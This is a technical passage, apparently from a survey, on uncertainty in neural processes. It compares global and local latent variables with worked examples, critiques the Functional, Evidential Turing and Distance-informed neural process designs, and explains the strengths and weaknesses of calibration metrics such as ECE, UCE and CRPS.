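Each of the 60,000 training images in MNIST is a separate function, and *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) describes the usual practice of taking random pixel subsets of random size as tasks. Tasks drawn from weather records are less independent. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues made rainfall tasks from one climate dataset by choosing a random date between 1981 and 2020 and a random tile of a region in central Europe. The roughly 14,600 dates cover many different rainfall patterns, but neighbouring days are similar and tiles from the same day show parts of the same pattern.

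A neural process can also be trained on a single dataset, such as a table of 1,000 rows or an image classifier's training set, by splitting random batches into context and target sets. The table has $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ subsets of ten rows, but they all come from the same function. The decoder can store that function in its weights and predict well from $x_t$ alone. The context set and $z$ then add no useful information, so latent collapse becomes the correct solution to the training problem. The remaining uncertainty, $\sigma_t$, is data uncertainty, because the model was never trained on another function that the data might have come from.

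For the sine wave with a gap, this removes the reason for using a neural process. All the targets lie in the two clusters, so no training step scores a prediction in the gap, and training doesn't directly constrain the decoder's error bar there. A deep ensemble trained on the same data at least has networks whose predictions can differ in the gap.

Tiles from a single map can substitute for separate functions if the terrain in distant places is nearly independent and follows the same statistics. The effective number of functions is then roughly the area of the map divided by the area over which values stay correlated, so overlapping tiles add little. The inputs should give positions relative to the tile, since absolute coordinates let the decoder memorise the map.

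To check whether the network uses the context or has stored the function in its weights, one can flip the sign of the context labels in a regression task, or shuffle them in a classification task, and predict the same targets again. If the predictions hardly change, the function is in the weights. The test set must also consist of whole functions not seen in training, such as other images, dates or regions. Testing on held-out rows from the same table measures only how well the network has learned one function, which an ordinary network can also learn.

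## Choosing between global and local latent variables

The latent variable $z$ of a neural process is global, but other designs use a local latent variable for each data point, and some use both. The choice determines which errors occur together and how much uncertainty more data can remove. Two models can differ in both respects and still make identical predictions at each individual point, so ordinary test scores are a poor way to detect these differences.

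### Shared and separate causes of error

Suppose someone plants one seed in each of many pots and wants to predict which will sprout. The seeds all come from one batch, which is equally likely to be healthy or old. Half of the pots have good soil and half have poor soil, but nobody recorded which. A healthy seed sprouts with probability 0.9 in good soil and 0.7 in poor soil, and an old seed with probability 0.5 in good soil and 0.3 in poor soil. The condition of the batch is a global latent variable because all the pots share it, while soil quality is a local latent variable because each pot has its own value.

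For any one pot, the probability of sprouting is 0.6, the average of the four cases. If the batch is old, this prediction is too high for all the pots together. We can infer the condition of the batch from the first results. Averaged over soils, a seed sprouts with probability 0.8 if the batch is healthy and 0.4 if it is old, so each success doubles the odds that the batch is healthy and each failure divides them by three. If eight of the first ten seeds sprout, the odds are $2^8/3^2$, or about 28 to 1. These ten results give no information about the soil in the eleventh pot.

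The weights of a Bayesian neural network are a global variable, and so are the masks of MC dropout if treated as draws from a posterior over weights. But most dropout layers draw a separate mask for each input in a batch, which leaves the predictive distribution at each input unchanged but makes the errors at different inputs look independent. To estimate the uncertainty of a total or an average, one has to apply the same mask to all the inputs. A latent neural process has the same problem if the program draws a new $z$ for each target.

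In regression, a local variable can also change the shape of the predictive distribution. Suppose each output is either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of its neighbours, plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. The best single Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation of about 1, and its average log-likelihood is −1.42. A local variable that determines the sign gives two narrow peaks and raises the average log-likelihood to 0.19. A global variable that determines the sign would give the same two peaks at each input, but every sampled curve would be entirely positive or entirely negative. A decoder that assigns probabilities to narrow bins, as TabPFN's does, can represent the two peaks without a latent variable.

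### Splitting the variance into three terms

Kandemir, Haussmann and colleagues (2021), in *Evidential Turing Processes*, separate the contributions of the two kinds of variable to a classifier's uncertainty. Let $\theta$ be the global variable and let $y$ be 1 if the label belongs to a given class and 0 otherwise. The probability of that class, $\pi$, varies from point to point even when $\theta$ is known, so it serves as the local variable. The derivation applies the law of total variance twice. According to this law, the variance of a quantity is the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance. Conditioning on $\theta$ gives

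$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta, x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[y \mid \theta, x]\big).$$

Once $\pi$ is known, $y$ has mean $\pi$ and variance $\pi(1-\pi)$. Applying the law again, now with $\theta$ held fixed, therefore gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid \theta, x] = \mathrm{Var}[\pi \mid \theta, x] + \mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi) \mid \theta, x],$$

and substituting this into the first equation produces three terms:

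$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi \mid \theta, x]\big)}_{\text{global}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[\pi \mid \theta, x]\big)}_{\text{local}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi) \mid \theta, x]}_{\text{label}}.$$

In the seed example, the global term is the variance of the two batch averages, 0.8 and 0.4. The local term is the variance between soils within a batch, and the label term is the randomness that remains once the batch and soil are known.

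| Term | Calculation | One pot | Average of 100 pots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | $0.2^2$ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Local | $0.1^2$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Label | $(0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21)/4$ | 0.19 | 0.0019 |
| Total | | 0.24 | 0.042 |

The last column gives the variance of the fraction of 100 seeds that sprout. Local and label variance shrink by a factor of 100 because they are independent between pots. The global term stays at 0.04 because all the pots share the same batch. Treating the whole variance as independent would give 0.24/100 = 0.0024, a standard deviation of 0.049 instead of 0.205. A forecaster who did this would give a range of about 0.5 to 0.7. The true fraction is almost always near 0.8 or 0.4, so the range would miss it about 98% of the time.

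More data reduces the global term but not the local one. After eight of ten seeds have sprouted, the global term falls from 0.04 to about 0.005, while the soils in the remaining pots are as uncertain as before. Kandemir and colleagues call the local term "irreducible model uncertainty", which conflicts with the usual definition of model uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce. Testing the soil would reduce the local term, because the soil would then be part of the input.

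To estimate the terms from a trained model, one can draw several values of $\theta$ and, for each, several local values at the same input. With only one local draw per value of $\theta$, the variance of the sampled probabilities in the seed example is 0.05, and all of it would look like model uncertainty, although a fifth comes from the soil.

### One label per point does not determine the local term

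With a single seed in each pot, the results depend only on the average sprouting rate within a batch. Suppose healthy seeds sprout with probability 0.9 in half the pots and 0.7 in the other half, depending on the soil. They produce the same pattern of successes as healthy seeds that always sprout with probability 0.8. The variance within the batch is 0.16 in both cases. In the first, 0.01 comes from the soil and 0.15 from chance, while in the second all of it comes from chance. Planting two seeds per pot would separate the cases only slightly, since both seeds would sprout in 65% of the pots if the soil matters and in 64% if it does not. Most classification datasets have one label per image, so something other than the labels has to set the local term.

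In evidential deep learning, a 2018 method with local variables only, this is the training objective. The network maps each input to a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. For two classes, a Dirichlet with parameters (8, 2) has a mean of 0.8 for the first class and a variance of 0.015. One with parameters (80, 20) has the same mean but a variance of 0.0016. If $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

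$$\sum_k \Big[\big(y_k - \mathbb{E}[\pi_k]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\pi_k]\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\pi \mid x)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

The label-dependent part of the loss always pushes the local variance down. Only the KL term, which pulls the Dirichlet towards a uniform distribution over class-probability vectors, keeps the variance above zero. The variance therefore depends on the chosen weight $\lambda$, so a wide Dirichlet is not by itself evidence that the class probability really varies between similar inputs.

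### What the decomposition predicts

Kandemir and colleagues use the decomposition to predict whether global or local variables should do better at three tasks. They expect models with only global variables, such as Bayesian neural networks, to fit the data better, because a single variable that governs all the points becomes more certain as data accumulate. They also expect these models to be better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source that the training data did not cover. An unusual input is less likely to depend on the parts of $\theta$ that the training data constrained, so its predictive distribution should be flatter. They expect models with only local variables to be better at measuring class overlap, because these models predict it directly from the input and need no approximate posterior over weights.

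The argument about class overlap depends on the label term, which for two classes ranks inputs in the same order as the error rate of the best possible classifier. Kandemir and colleagues describe the two quantities as proportional, but they prove only that the order is the same. When the class probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the best classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 50%, while the label variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

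The predictions about global variables assume that uncertainty about $\theta$ shrinks with data and stays wide where data are missing. Neither assumption holds reliably for mean-field networks or for MC dropout with a fixed rate. Kandemir and colleagues compared a global-only model with a local-only model on five datasets, using likelihood, OOD detection and calibration error. Each of the three predictions was correct on three of the five datasets, which is weak support for the theory.

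### The Evidential Turing Process

Kandemir and colleagues call a model with both global and local latent variables a complete Bayesian model. Their version, the Evidential Turing Process, adds a memory to a classifier so that the classifier can use information from context sets without needing a context set at test time.

Each memory cell $r$ stores a vector $m_r$ with one component per class. When the model uses the memory, it draws a noisy copy $z_r$ of each vector, with a noise variance of 0.1. To classify an image $x$, the model uses a network with weights $w$ to turn it into a query $v_w(x)$. Attention then averages the cells, giving more weight to those more similar to the query. The exponentials of this average are the parameters of a Dirichlet prior on the image's class probabilities $\pi$. For the prediction itself, the model also feeds the query directly into the function that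 sets the Dirichlet's parameters. The memory and the network weights $w$ are global, and the class probabilities are local.

During training, gradient steps on the ELBO alternate with a separate rule for updating the memory. Leaving out the average over the random copies, the rule is

$$m_r \leftarrow \tanh\Big(\gamma\, m_r + (1-\gamma)\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\phi_r(x)\,\big[\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \mathrm{soft}(v_w(x))\big]\Big).$$

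Here $\phi_r(x)$ is the attention weight between the image and the cell, $\mathrm{onehot}(y)$ has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathrm{soft}(v_w(x))$ turns the query into class probabilities. Each context example adds its label and the network's current prediction to the cells it resembles. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the tanh keeps the stored values between −1 and 1.

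At test time the model keeps its memory and needs only the new image, so it can work as an ordinary classifier. To adapt to a new task, it would first have to update the memory with labelled examples, whereas a neural process takes a new context set as input.

The memory's uncertainty also need not shrink with more data as the theory requires. The update rule changes the stored vectors but leaves the noise variance at 0.1, however many examples the memory has absorbed. Kandemir and colleagues' general formula averages over random weights too, but their formula for the classification model averages over the memory alone. More data can make the predictions less sensitive to the noise, but, as with a fixed dropout rate, nothing in the design makes the global term follow Bayes' rule.

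### The Functional Neural Process

The Functional Neural Process (FNP), from Louizos, Schutte and colleagues (2019), in *The Functional Neural Process*, has no explicit global latent variable. It predicts each output from the labels of similar points, in five steps:

1. A network maps each input $x_i$ to a Gaussian distribution over a short vector, the embedding $u_i$, and the model draws a value from it.
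2. A fixed set of labelled points, usually a random part of the training set, serves as the reference set.
3. The model decides at random which reference points are parents of point $i$. Reference point $j$ becomes a parent with probability $g_{ij} = \exp(-\tfrac{\tau}{2}|u_i - u_j|^2)$, where training adjusts $\tau$.
4. The parents and their labels determine the distribution of a local latent variable $z_i$.
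5. A decoder turns $z_i$ into a predictive distribution for $y_i$.

If $A_{ij}$ is 1 when $j$ is a parent of $i$ and 0 otherwise, the distribution in step 4 is

$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(C_i\sum_j A_{ij}\,\mu(x_j, y_j),\;\exp\big(C_i\sum_j A_{ij}\,\nu(x_j, y_j)\big)\Big), \qquad C_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j A_{ij} + \epsilon}.$$

The functions $\mu$ and $\nu$ encode a reference point and its label as a mean and a log-variance. The factor $C_i$ turns the sums into averages over the parents, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

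Reference points can also be parents of each other. To avoid circular dependencies, the model ranks them by their embeddings and allows parents only from lower ranks. This gives a valid distribution over functions that does not depend on the order of the data. A theorem of de Finetti then implies that some Bayesian model with a global variable has the same joint distribution. Louizos and colleagues do not have to specify that variable or its prior, and instead specify which points should depend on each other.

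Training maximises an ELBO on a single dataset, not on a collection of tasks. A network outputs a distribution for each $z_i$ from the input alone, and the KL term compares it with the distribution implied by the parents. This favours embeddings that place points close together when their labels help predict each other. Because gradients cannot pass through binary choices, the model replaces the parent indicators with smooth values during training, much as concrete dropout does with its masks. Each minibatch must include the whole reference set, but can contain any of the other training points.

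### When a point has no parents

Suppose there are two reference points with one-dimensional embeddings at 0 and 1, and $\tau = 1$. A new point at 0.5 has each of them as a parent with probability 0.88, and has no parent with probability 0.014. For a new point at 5, these link probabilities fall to about 0.000004 and 0.0003, so it almost never has a parent. Without parents, both sums in the formula for $z_i$ are zero, so the local variable has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance $\exp(0) = 1$.

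The decoder's only input is $z_i$, so the predictive distribution is the same for all points without parents. Similarly, a Gaussian process with a common bell-shaped kernel returns to its prior far from the data. However, the neural process's prediction at these points is not necessarily cautious, because its width depends on how the decoder maps a standard normal draw to an output.

The fallback also prevents the model from continuing a trend. For the curve $y = x^3$ with data between −4 and 4, the value at $x = 6$ is 216. A straight line that continues the slope at $x = 4$ gives 160, which is much closer than a constant near the average of the data. Louizos and colleagues therefore propose a variant, FNP+, whose decoder also receives the embedding $u_i$. FNP+ can continue a trend, but the fallback no longer guarantees anything about its error bars, because the decoder can produce narrow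 ones from $u_i$ alone. Making $u_i$ larger relative to $z_i$ brings FNP+ closer to an ordinary network.

The FNP resembles a Gaussian process mainly in its predictions at single points. In a Gaussian process, errors at neighbouring points in a gap are strongly correlated. In the FNP, each new point's parents and local variables are drawn separately, so once the reference labels are known, new points depend on each other only through the random embeddings of the reference points. If those embeddings are nearly certain, the FNP treats the errors as nearly independent, and the error bar for an average over the gap can be far too narrow, as in the seed example.

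The reference set also limits how the model learns after training. A new labelled point changes other predictions only if someone adds it to the set or retrains the model. Using too small a set can also greatly increase test error. On MNIST, the FNP's test error was 30.6% with 50 reference digits and 0.9% with 100.

### Two toy regressions

Louizos and colleagues compared both versions with MC dropout, a latent neural process and a Gaussian process on two small problems. The first has 12 inputs between 0 and 0.6 and 8 between 0.8 and 1, which leaves a gap in the middle of the data. The outputs follow

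$$y = (x+\epsilon) + \sin\big(4(x+\epsilon)\big) + \sin\big(13(x+\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.03. The second has 20 inputs between −4 and 4, with $y = x^3$ plus noise of standard deviation 3. The FNP used ten random reference points in each case.

In the first problem, the FNP's error bars widened in the gap much like those of the Gaussian process, while MC dropout and the neural process were overconfident there. In the second, the FNP quickly moved to a flat prediction outside the data. MC dropout and the neural process extrapolated better, with uncertainty that grew roughly linearly. FNP+ had wide error bars in the gap and could also extrapolate, but it needed free bits to make it use $z_i$. Free bits change the training objective so that the KL term can reach a certain size without a penalty. These findings all come from plots, and Louizos and colleagues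 report no scores for them.

The comparison also disadvantages the two baselines more than is apparent. The MC dropout network had one hidden layer of 100 units, with a dropout rate of 0.5 on that layer and no dropout on the inputs. If it used ReLU units, as the other networks did, its spread is a convex function of the input and cannot peak in a gap, as Foong and colleagues proved. In that case, the result was certain before training began and does not apply to deeper dropout networks.

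The neural process learned from random subsets of the same 20 points, so all its training tasks came from one function and none had a target in the gap. A neural process trained on thousands of such curves might have behaved differently. The experiment shows that the FNP can produce sensible error bars from a single small dataset, but it provides little evidence about global latent variables in the setting Garnelo and colleagues designed them for.

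### The Distance-informed Neural Process

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (Venkataramanan and Denzler, 2025) combines a global variable $z_G$, which represents the task as in an ordinary neural process, with a local variable $z_t$ for each target. Each local variable depends on the distances between the target's embedding and those of the context points. The ELBO has a KL term for each kind of variable.

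Distances between embeddings are useful only if the network roughly preserves the distances between inputs. Otherwise it may map an unfamiliar input onto a familiar embedding. The design therefore aims for a bi-Lipschitz embedding $h$, one for which some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ satisfy

$$L_1\,|x - x'| \le |h(x) - h(x')| \le L_2\,|x - x'|.$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps. Training encourages both through a penalty on the weight matrices. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. If layer $l$ has smallest and largest singular values $\sigma_{\min}^l$ and $\sigma_{\max}^l$, the penalty is

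$$\sum_l \Big[\max(0,\, 0.1 - \sigma_{\min}^l)^2 + \max(0,\, \sigma_{\max}^l - 1)^2\Big].$$

The main experiments use limits of 0.1 and 1. With these limits, a layer with values 0.05 and 1.3 adds 0.0025 + 0.09 to the loss.

The lower limit is a weak guarantee because the effects of the layers multiply. Three layers that each shrink a distance by a factor of ten incur no penalty, but together they bring two inputs a thousand times closer. The guarantee cannot hold for all possible images, because a 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers and its embedding of 256, and no continuous function can keep all points apart when it maps a space to one with fewer dimensions. The network might still keep realistic photographs apart, since they occupy only a small part of the space, but the penalty does not ensure this.

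### Do the attention weights vanish?

The local variable's prior uses attention weights that depend on the distance between embeddings. With embeddings of dimension $d_u$, context point $c$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_t^c = \frac{\exp(-|u_t - u_c|/\sqrt{d_u})}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-|u_t - u_{c'}|/\sqrt{d_u})}.$$

The weights always sum to one, because the denominator in their formula is the sum of the numerators over all the context points. Moving a target away from the context increases all the distances by similar amounts, and the common increase cancels. This contradicts Venkataramanan and Denzler's statement that the weights tend towards zero when a target lies far from the context, and that the local prior therefore approaches a standard normal, as in the FNP.

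The table shows this for context embeddings at 0 and 1 with $d_u = 1$. The third column adds 1 to the denominator, which is one possible fix. The last column uses the same two points as an FNP's reference set, with $\tau = 1$.

| Target embedding | Published weights | Weights with 1 added to the denominator | Chance of no parents in the FNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.01 |
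| 2 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.01, 0.02 | over 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |

With the published weights, a target at 100 has exactly the same local prior as a target at 2. The FNP also averages over parents, but it can return to the standard normal because it first determines separately whether each link exists. The Evidential Turing Process normalises its attention weights in the same way as the Distance-informed Neural Process, so it also always retrieves a mixture of its stored cells, however unfamiliar the image.

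Another problem is that the variance of $z_t$ is printed as $\sum_c \exp(\alpha_t^c s_c)$, where $s_c$ is the log-variance from context point $c$. With 30 context points, this formula would give a variance of 30 instead of 1 even if all the weights did vanish. With equal weights and $s_c = -4$ everywhere, it gives 26.3. Moving the exponential outside the sum, as in the FNP, gives 0.018, so the printed version is probably a misprint. Correcting it does not change the weights, which still sum to one.

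In Venkataramanan and Denzler's plots, the model's error bars mostly widen outside the range of the training inputs. The decoder also receives the target's embedding, so it can respond to an unfamiliar location without help from the local prior. But it learned this response only from inputs inside the range, so nothing guarantees wide error bars elsewhere. Venkataramanan and Denzler attribute occasional overconfidence to the distance constraint being approximate, and the attention formula is another possible cause. Their public code may differ from the printed equations, which a user can check by moving a target far from the context and printing the mean and variance of its local prior.

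### The arguments for each kind

Garnelo and colleagues prefer a global variable because all the information from the context passes through a single quantity with a Bayesian interpretation. Without context, its distribution is a prior learned from the training tasks. Once context is available, the distribution acts as a posterior, which can serve as the prior when more observations arrive. Garnelo and colleagues also object to giving the decoder a second, deterministic path from the context, because this makes the role of the global variable unclear. In later experiments, attentive models learned to ignore $z$, which supported this concern.

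Louizos and colleagues argue that it is easier to specify that similar inputs should have related outputs than to choose a prior for a network's weights, and local variables let a designer build in that assumption directly. Venkataramanan and Denzler add that a single global variable limits what a model can express and does not capture relations between nearby points.

Kim and colleagues' cross-attention also makes predictions depend on nearby points, but its summaries are deterministic, so a model can use local information without local randomness. Comparisons often change both at once. On CIFAR-10, Venkataramanan and Denzler's model had an ECE of 0.011 with both its local and global paths, 0.016 without the global path and 0.046 without the local path. Removing the local path also removes the attention that selects relevant context points, so the increase in ECE can't be attributed to the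 loss of the random local variable alone. Removing only the distance penalty from the full model raised the ECE to 0.042, which suggests that the penalty matters about as much as the local path.

The same experiment is a poor test of global variables because all the context sets came from one training collection, so there were no separate tasks for $z_G$ to distinguish. Accuracy stayed between 91.9% and 92.0% whether the context held 50 images or 500, as expected if the network had stored the classification rule in its weights.

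Decisions about one input at a time need only a well-calibrated predictive distribution, so neither kind of latent variable is strictly necessary. Predicting totals, averages or whole curves requires a model of how errors at different inputs are correlated. Choosing which measurements to take next requires this too, because a measurement at one input can reduce uncertainty at another only if they share a source of uncertainty. A single global latent variable is the simplest way to model the correlation. The convolutional neural process, which has a grid of latent variables, offers a compromise between global and local variables for quantities such as rainfall or temperature, where errors are similar at neighbouring places but not across a continent.

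## Measuring accuracy, calibration and OOD detection

Accuracy is the share of correct answers and does not take the stated probabilities into account. Measures that use the probabilities assess different properties, so the choice of measure can change which method scores best. A poor model can also score well on any of these measures.

### Scores for the whole predictive distribution

Let $q_k$ be the probability that a classifier gives to class $k$, and let $y$ be the class that occurs. For one test point, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are

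$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\log q_y, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \sum_k \big(q_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the class that occurs and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both, and papers report averages over the test set. For two-class problems some software counts only one of the classes, which halves the Brier score.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, split the expected scores into two parts. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $H(p)$ for their entropy, then

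$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Brier}] = \Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big) + \sum_k (q_k-p_k)^2.$$

The first part is data uncertainty, which no model can remove. The second part is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model assigns it 0.55, the second part is 0.29 for the NLL and 0.245 for the Brier score. Accuracy is unaffected because the model still gives "cat" the highest probability.

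Neither the negative log-likelihood (NLL) nor the Brier score isolates calibration, so a more accurate model can get a better NLL despite being worse calibrated. The NLL also depends heavily on rare, confident mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each get 99 of 100 two-class cases right. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.99 in those 99 cases and one in a million in the remaining case. The second gives its predicted class 0.9 in every case. The first has the worse NLL (0.148 against 0.127) but the better Brier score (0.020 against 0.036). A single case can add at most 2 to the Brier total, so giving the true class a probability of one in a thousand scores almost the same as giving it one in a million, which matters when the rare event is the one to guard against.

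In regression, the NLL uses the probability density at the observed value, so it depends on the units. Converting metres to centimetres adds $\log 100$, or 4.6, to every case. Only differences between models on the same data and scale mean anything. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids logarithms. With $F$ as the cumulative predictive distribution,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \big(F(t) - \mathbb{1}[t \ge y]\big)^2\,dt.$$

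The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the units of the output and equals the absolute error when a model predicts a single value. It penalizes overconfidence less heavily than the negative log-likelihood (NLL). If an observation is 1 away from the mean of a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation 1, the NLL is 1.4 and the CRPS is 0.60. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the NLL is 48.6, but the CRPS is only 0.94. A model with error bars ten times too narrow can therefore still have a fairly good CRPS.

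### Expected calibration error

To compute the ECE, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_k$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\big|.$$

A classifier that always predicts the class frequencies has an ECE near zero, but its predictions are useless. With ten equally common classes, it assigns each class a probability of 0.1 and is right 10% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. Its NLL of 2.30 and Brier score of 0.9 are both poor.

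A small test set can also make a well-calibrated model's ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated classifier always has confidence 0.8, its observed accuracy in a bin of $m$ points has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/m}$, and the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that. This gives an ECE of about 7% when bins hold 20 points and 1% when they hold 1,000. Adding more bins of 20 points does not lower the ECE, because it averages absolute gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel.

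In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image classifier. With 200 test points and the usual 15 bins of equal width, the measured calibration error was systematically large, even though the true error was zero. This bias is smaller when confidences are close to 1. At a confidence of 0.99, bins of 20 points give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 1.6%. A cautious method can therefore look worse than a confident one when both are perfectly calibrated. If a shift lowers the confidences, the bias rises even if calibration stays the same.

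Binning can also hide calibration errors. Suppose that half the points in a bin have confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.92, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.88. The bin's average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.90, so it adds nothing to the ECE. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that most confidences of convolutional networks fall into one or two of the 15 equal-width bins, and that this made the ECE too low for some models.

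The best number of bins balances these two errors. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a bound on the total bias, and this bound is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test points. Halving the bound then requires eight times as many labelled test points.

Roelofs and colleagues found that estimates of calibration error are less biased with equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of points. Their estimator uses as many of these bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They also tested estimators by using them to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their reference calculation for three classifiers, and the new estimator did so for seven.

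Another approach removes the bias directly. In the first example, sampling noise alone gives a calibrated bin an expected squared gap of $0.16/20 = 0.008$. Multiplying the errors of two different points and averaging over all pairs instead gives an expected value of zero. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses an estimator of this kind to build an interval for the squared calibration error.

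*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second classifier, which predicts the label from the model's predicted probabilities. To estimate the average absolute gap, the second classifier only has to identify whether each predicted probability is too high or too low. Mistakes matter little where the gap is small.

With any of these estimators, one can draw artificial labels from the model's predicted probabilities, compute the ECE, and repeat this many times. The results give the range of ECE values expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences on a test set of this size. A measured ECE within that range is no evidence of miscalibration.

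### Uncertainty calibration error

*Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* proposes the uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which compares the error rate in each bin with the average entropy of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{UCE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{err}(B_k) - \mathrm{uncert}(B_k)\big|.$$

The entropy is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) argues for the UCE on the grounds that it depends less on the number of bins and is not zero for a model that only predicts class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, that model has a scaled entropy of 1 and an error rate of 0.9, so its UCE is 0.1.

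Uncertainty calibration error (UCE) measures the gap between a classifier's scaled entropy and its error rate, but these generally differ even when the predicted probabilities are correct. In a two-class problem, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidence 0.8 has an error rate of 0.2 and a scaled entropy of 0.72, so its UCE is 0.52. Raising its confidence to 0.97 while its accuracy stays at 80% would reduce the UCE to almost zero, so a low UCE in classification can be a sign of overconfidence.

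The regression version has the same name but compares quantities that should match. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) sets it beside the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). Both sort predictions into $M$ bins by stated variance. If $\mathrm{MSE}_k$ is the mean squared error in a bin and $\mathrm{MV}_k$ the mean stated variance, then

$$\mathrm{UCE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{MSE}_k - \mathrm{MV}_k\big|, \qquad \mathrm{ENCE} = \frac1M\sum_k \frac{\big|\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}_k} - \sqrt{\mathrm{MV}_k}\big|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{MV}_k}}.$$

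Suppose predictions fall into two equal-sized bins. In the first, the stated standard deviation is 0.1 and the typical error is 0.2. In the second, they are 10 and 10.1. The UCE is 1.02, nearly all of it from the second bin, where errors are only 1% larger than stated. The ENCE is 0.505, nearly all of it from the first bin, where errors are twice as large as stated. Both metrics are about zero for a model that always predicts the overall average and uses the overall standard deviation as its error bar.

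### Interval coverage and standardised errors

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside their prediction intervals. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of the interval for observation $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{1}[l_i \le y_i \le u_i].$$

If a model's Gaussian predictions are correct, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice what the model predicts, only 38% fall within that interval, and 67% fall within the nominal 95% interval.

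Widening the intervals can raise coverage, so coverage should be reported with average interval width. Good average coverage can also hide local failures. For example, if half the test points lie near the training data and half lie in a gap in that data, nominal 95% intervals that cover 100% of the first half and 90% of the second have 95% coverage overall.

The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) combines the two quantities. Let $w$ be the average width divided by the range of the outputs, $c$ the coverage and $\lambda$ the nominal level:

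$$\mathrm{CWC} = w\,\Big(1 + \mathbb{1}[c<\lambda]\;e^{-\eta(c-\lambda)}\Big).$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the penalty for low coverage. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the score doubles when coverage drops from 0.950 to just below 0.950. Intervals of zero width get a CWC of zero, the best possible value, even if they cover nothing.

Standardised errors also account for the size of each miss. For an observation $y_i$ with predicted mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the standardised error is $z_i = (y_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$. The standard deviation of these values should be 1, and it is 2 when errors are twice as large as stated. It does not detect a constant bias, because if every predicted mean is one standard deviation too high, the $z_i$ can still have a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of −1. The root mean square, $\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2}$, detects this bias because it would be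 1.41 instead of 1.

In both versions, opposite faults can cancel out. If half the standardised errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half 1.32, the overall value is about 1. A single outlier can have the same effect, since 999 values with a standard deviation of 0.9 and one value of 14 also give almost exactly 1.

In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) tested 13 regression measures on 26 datasets. They found the ENCE and CWC the most dependable, but many of the measures disagreed about whether the same recalibration had helped, so a researcher could pick whichever one shows success. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) shows that comparing the mean squared error with the mean variance becomes unreliable when a few values are very large, and suggests that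 the ENCE has the same weakness. The mean square of the $z_i$ was less sensitive to such values. Neither the ENCE nor the CWC is safe to use alone, and coverage, width and standardised errors are easier to interpret when reported separately.

### Why detecting strange inputs is a different ability

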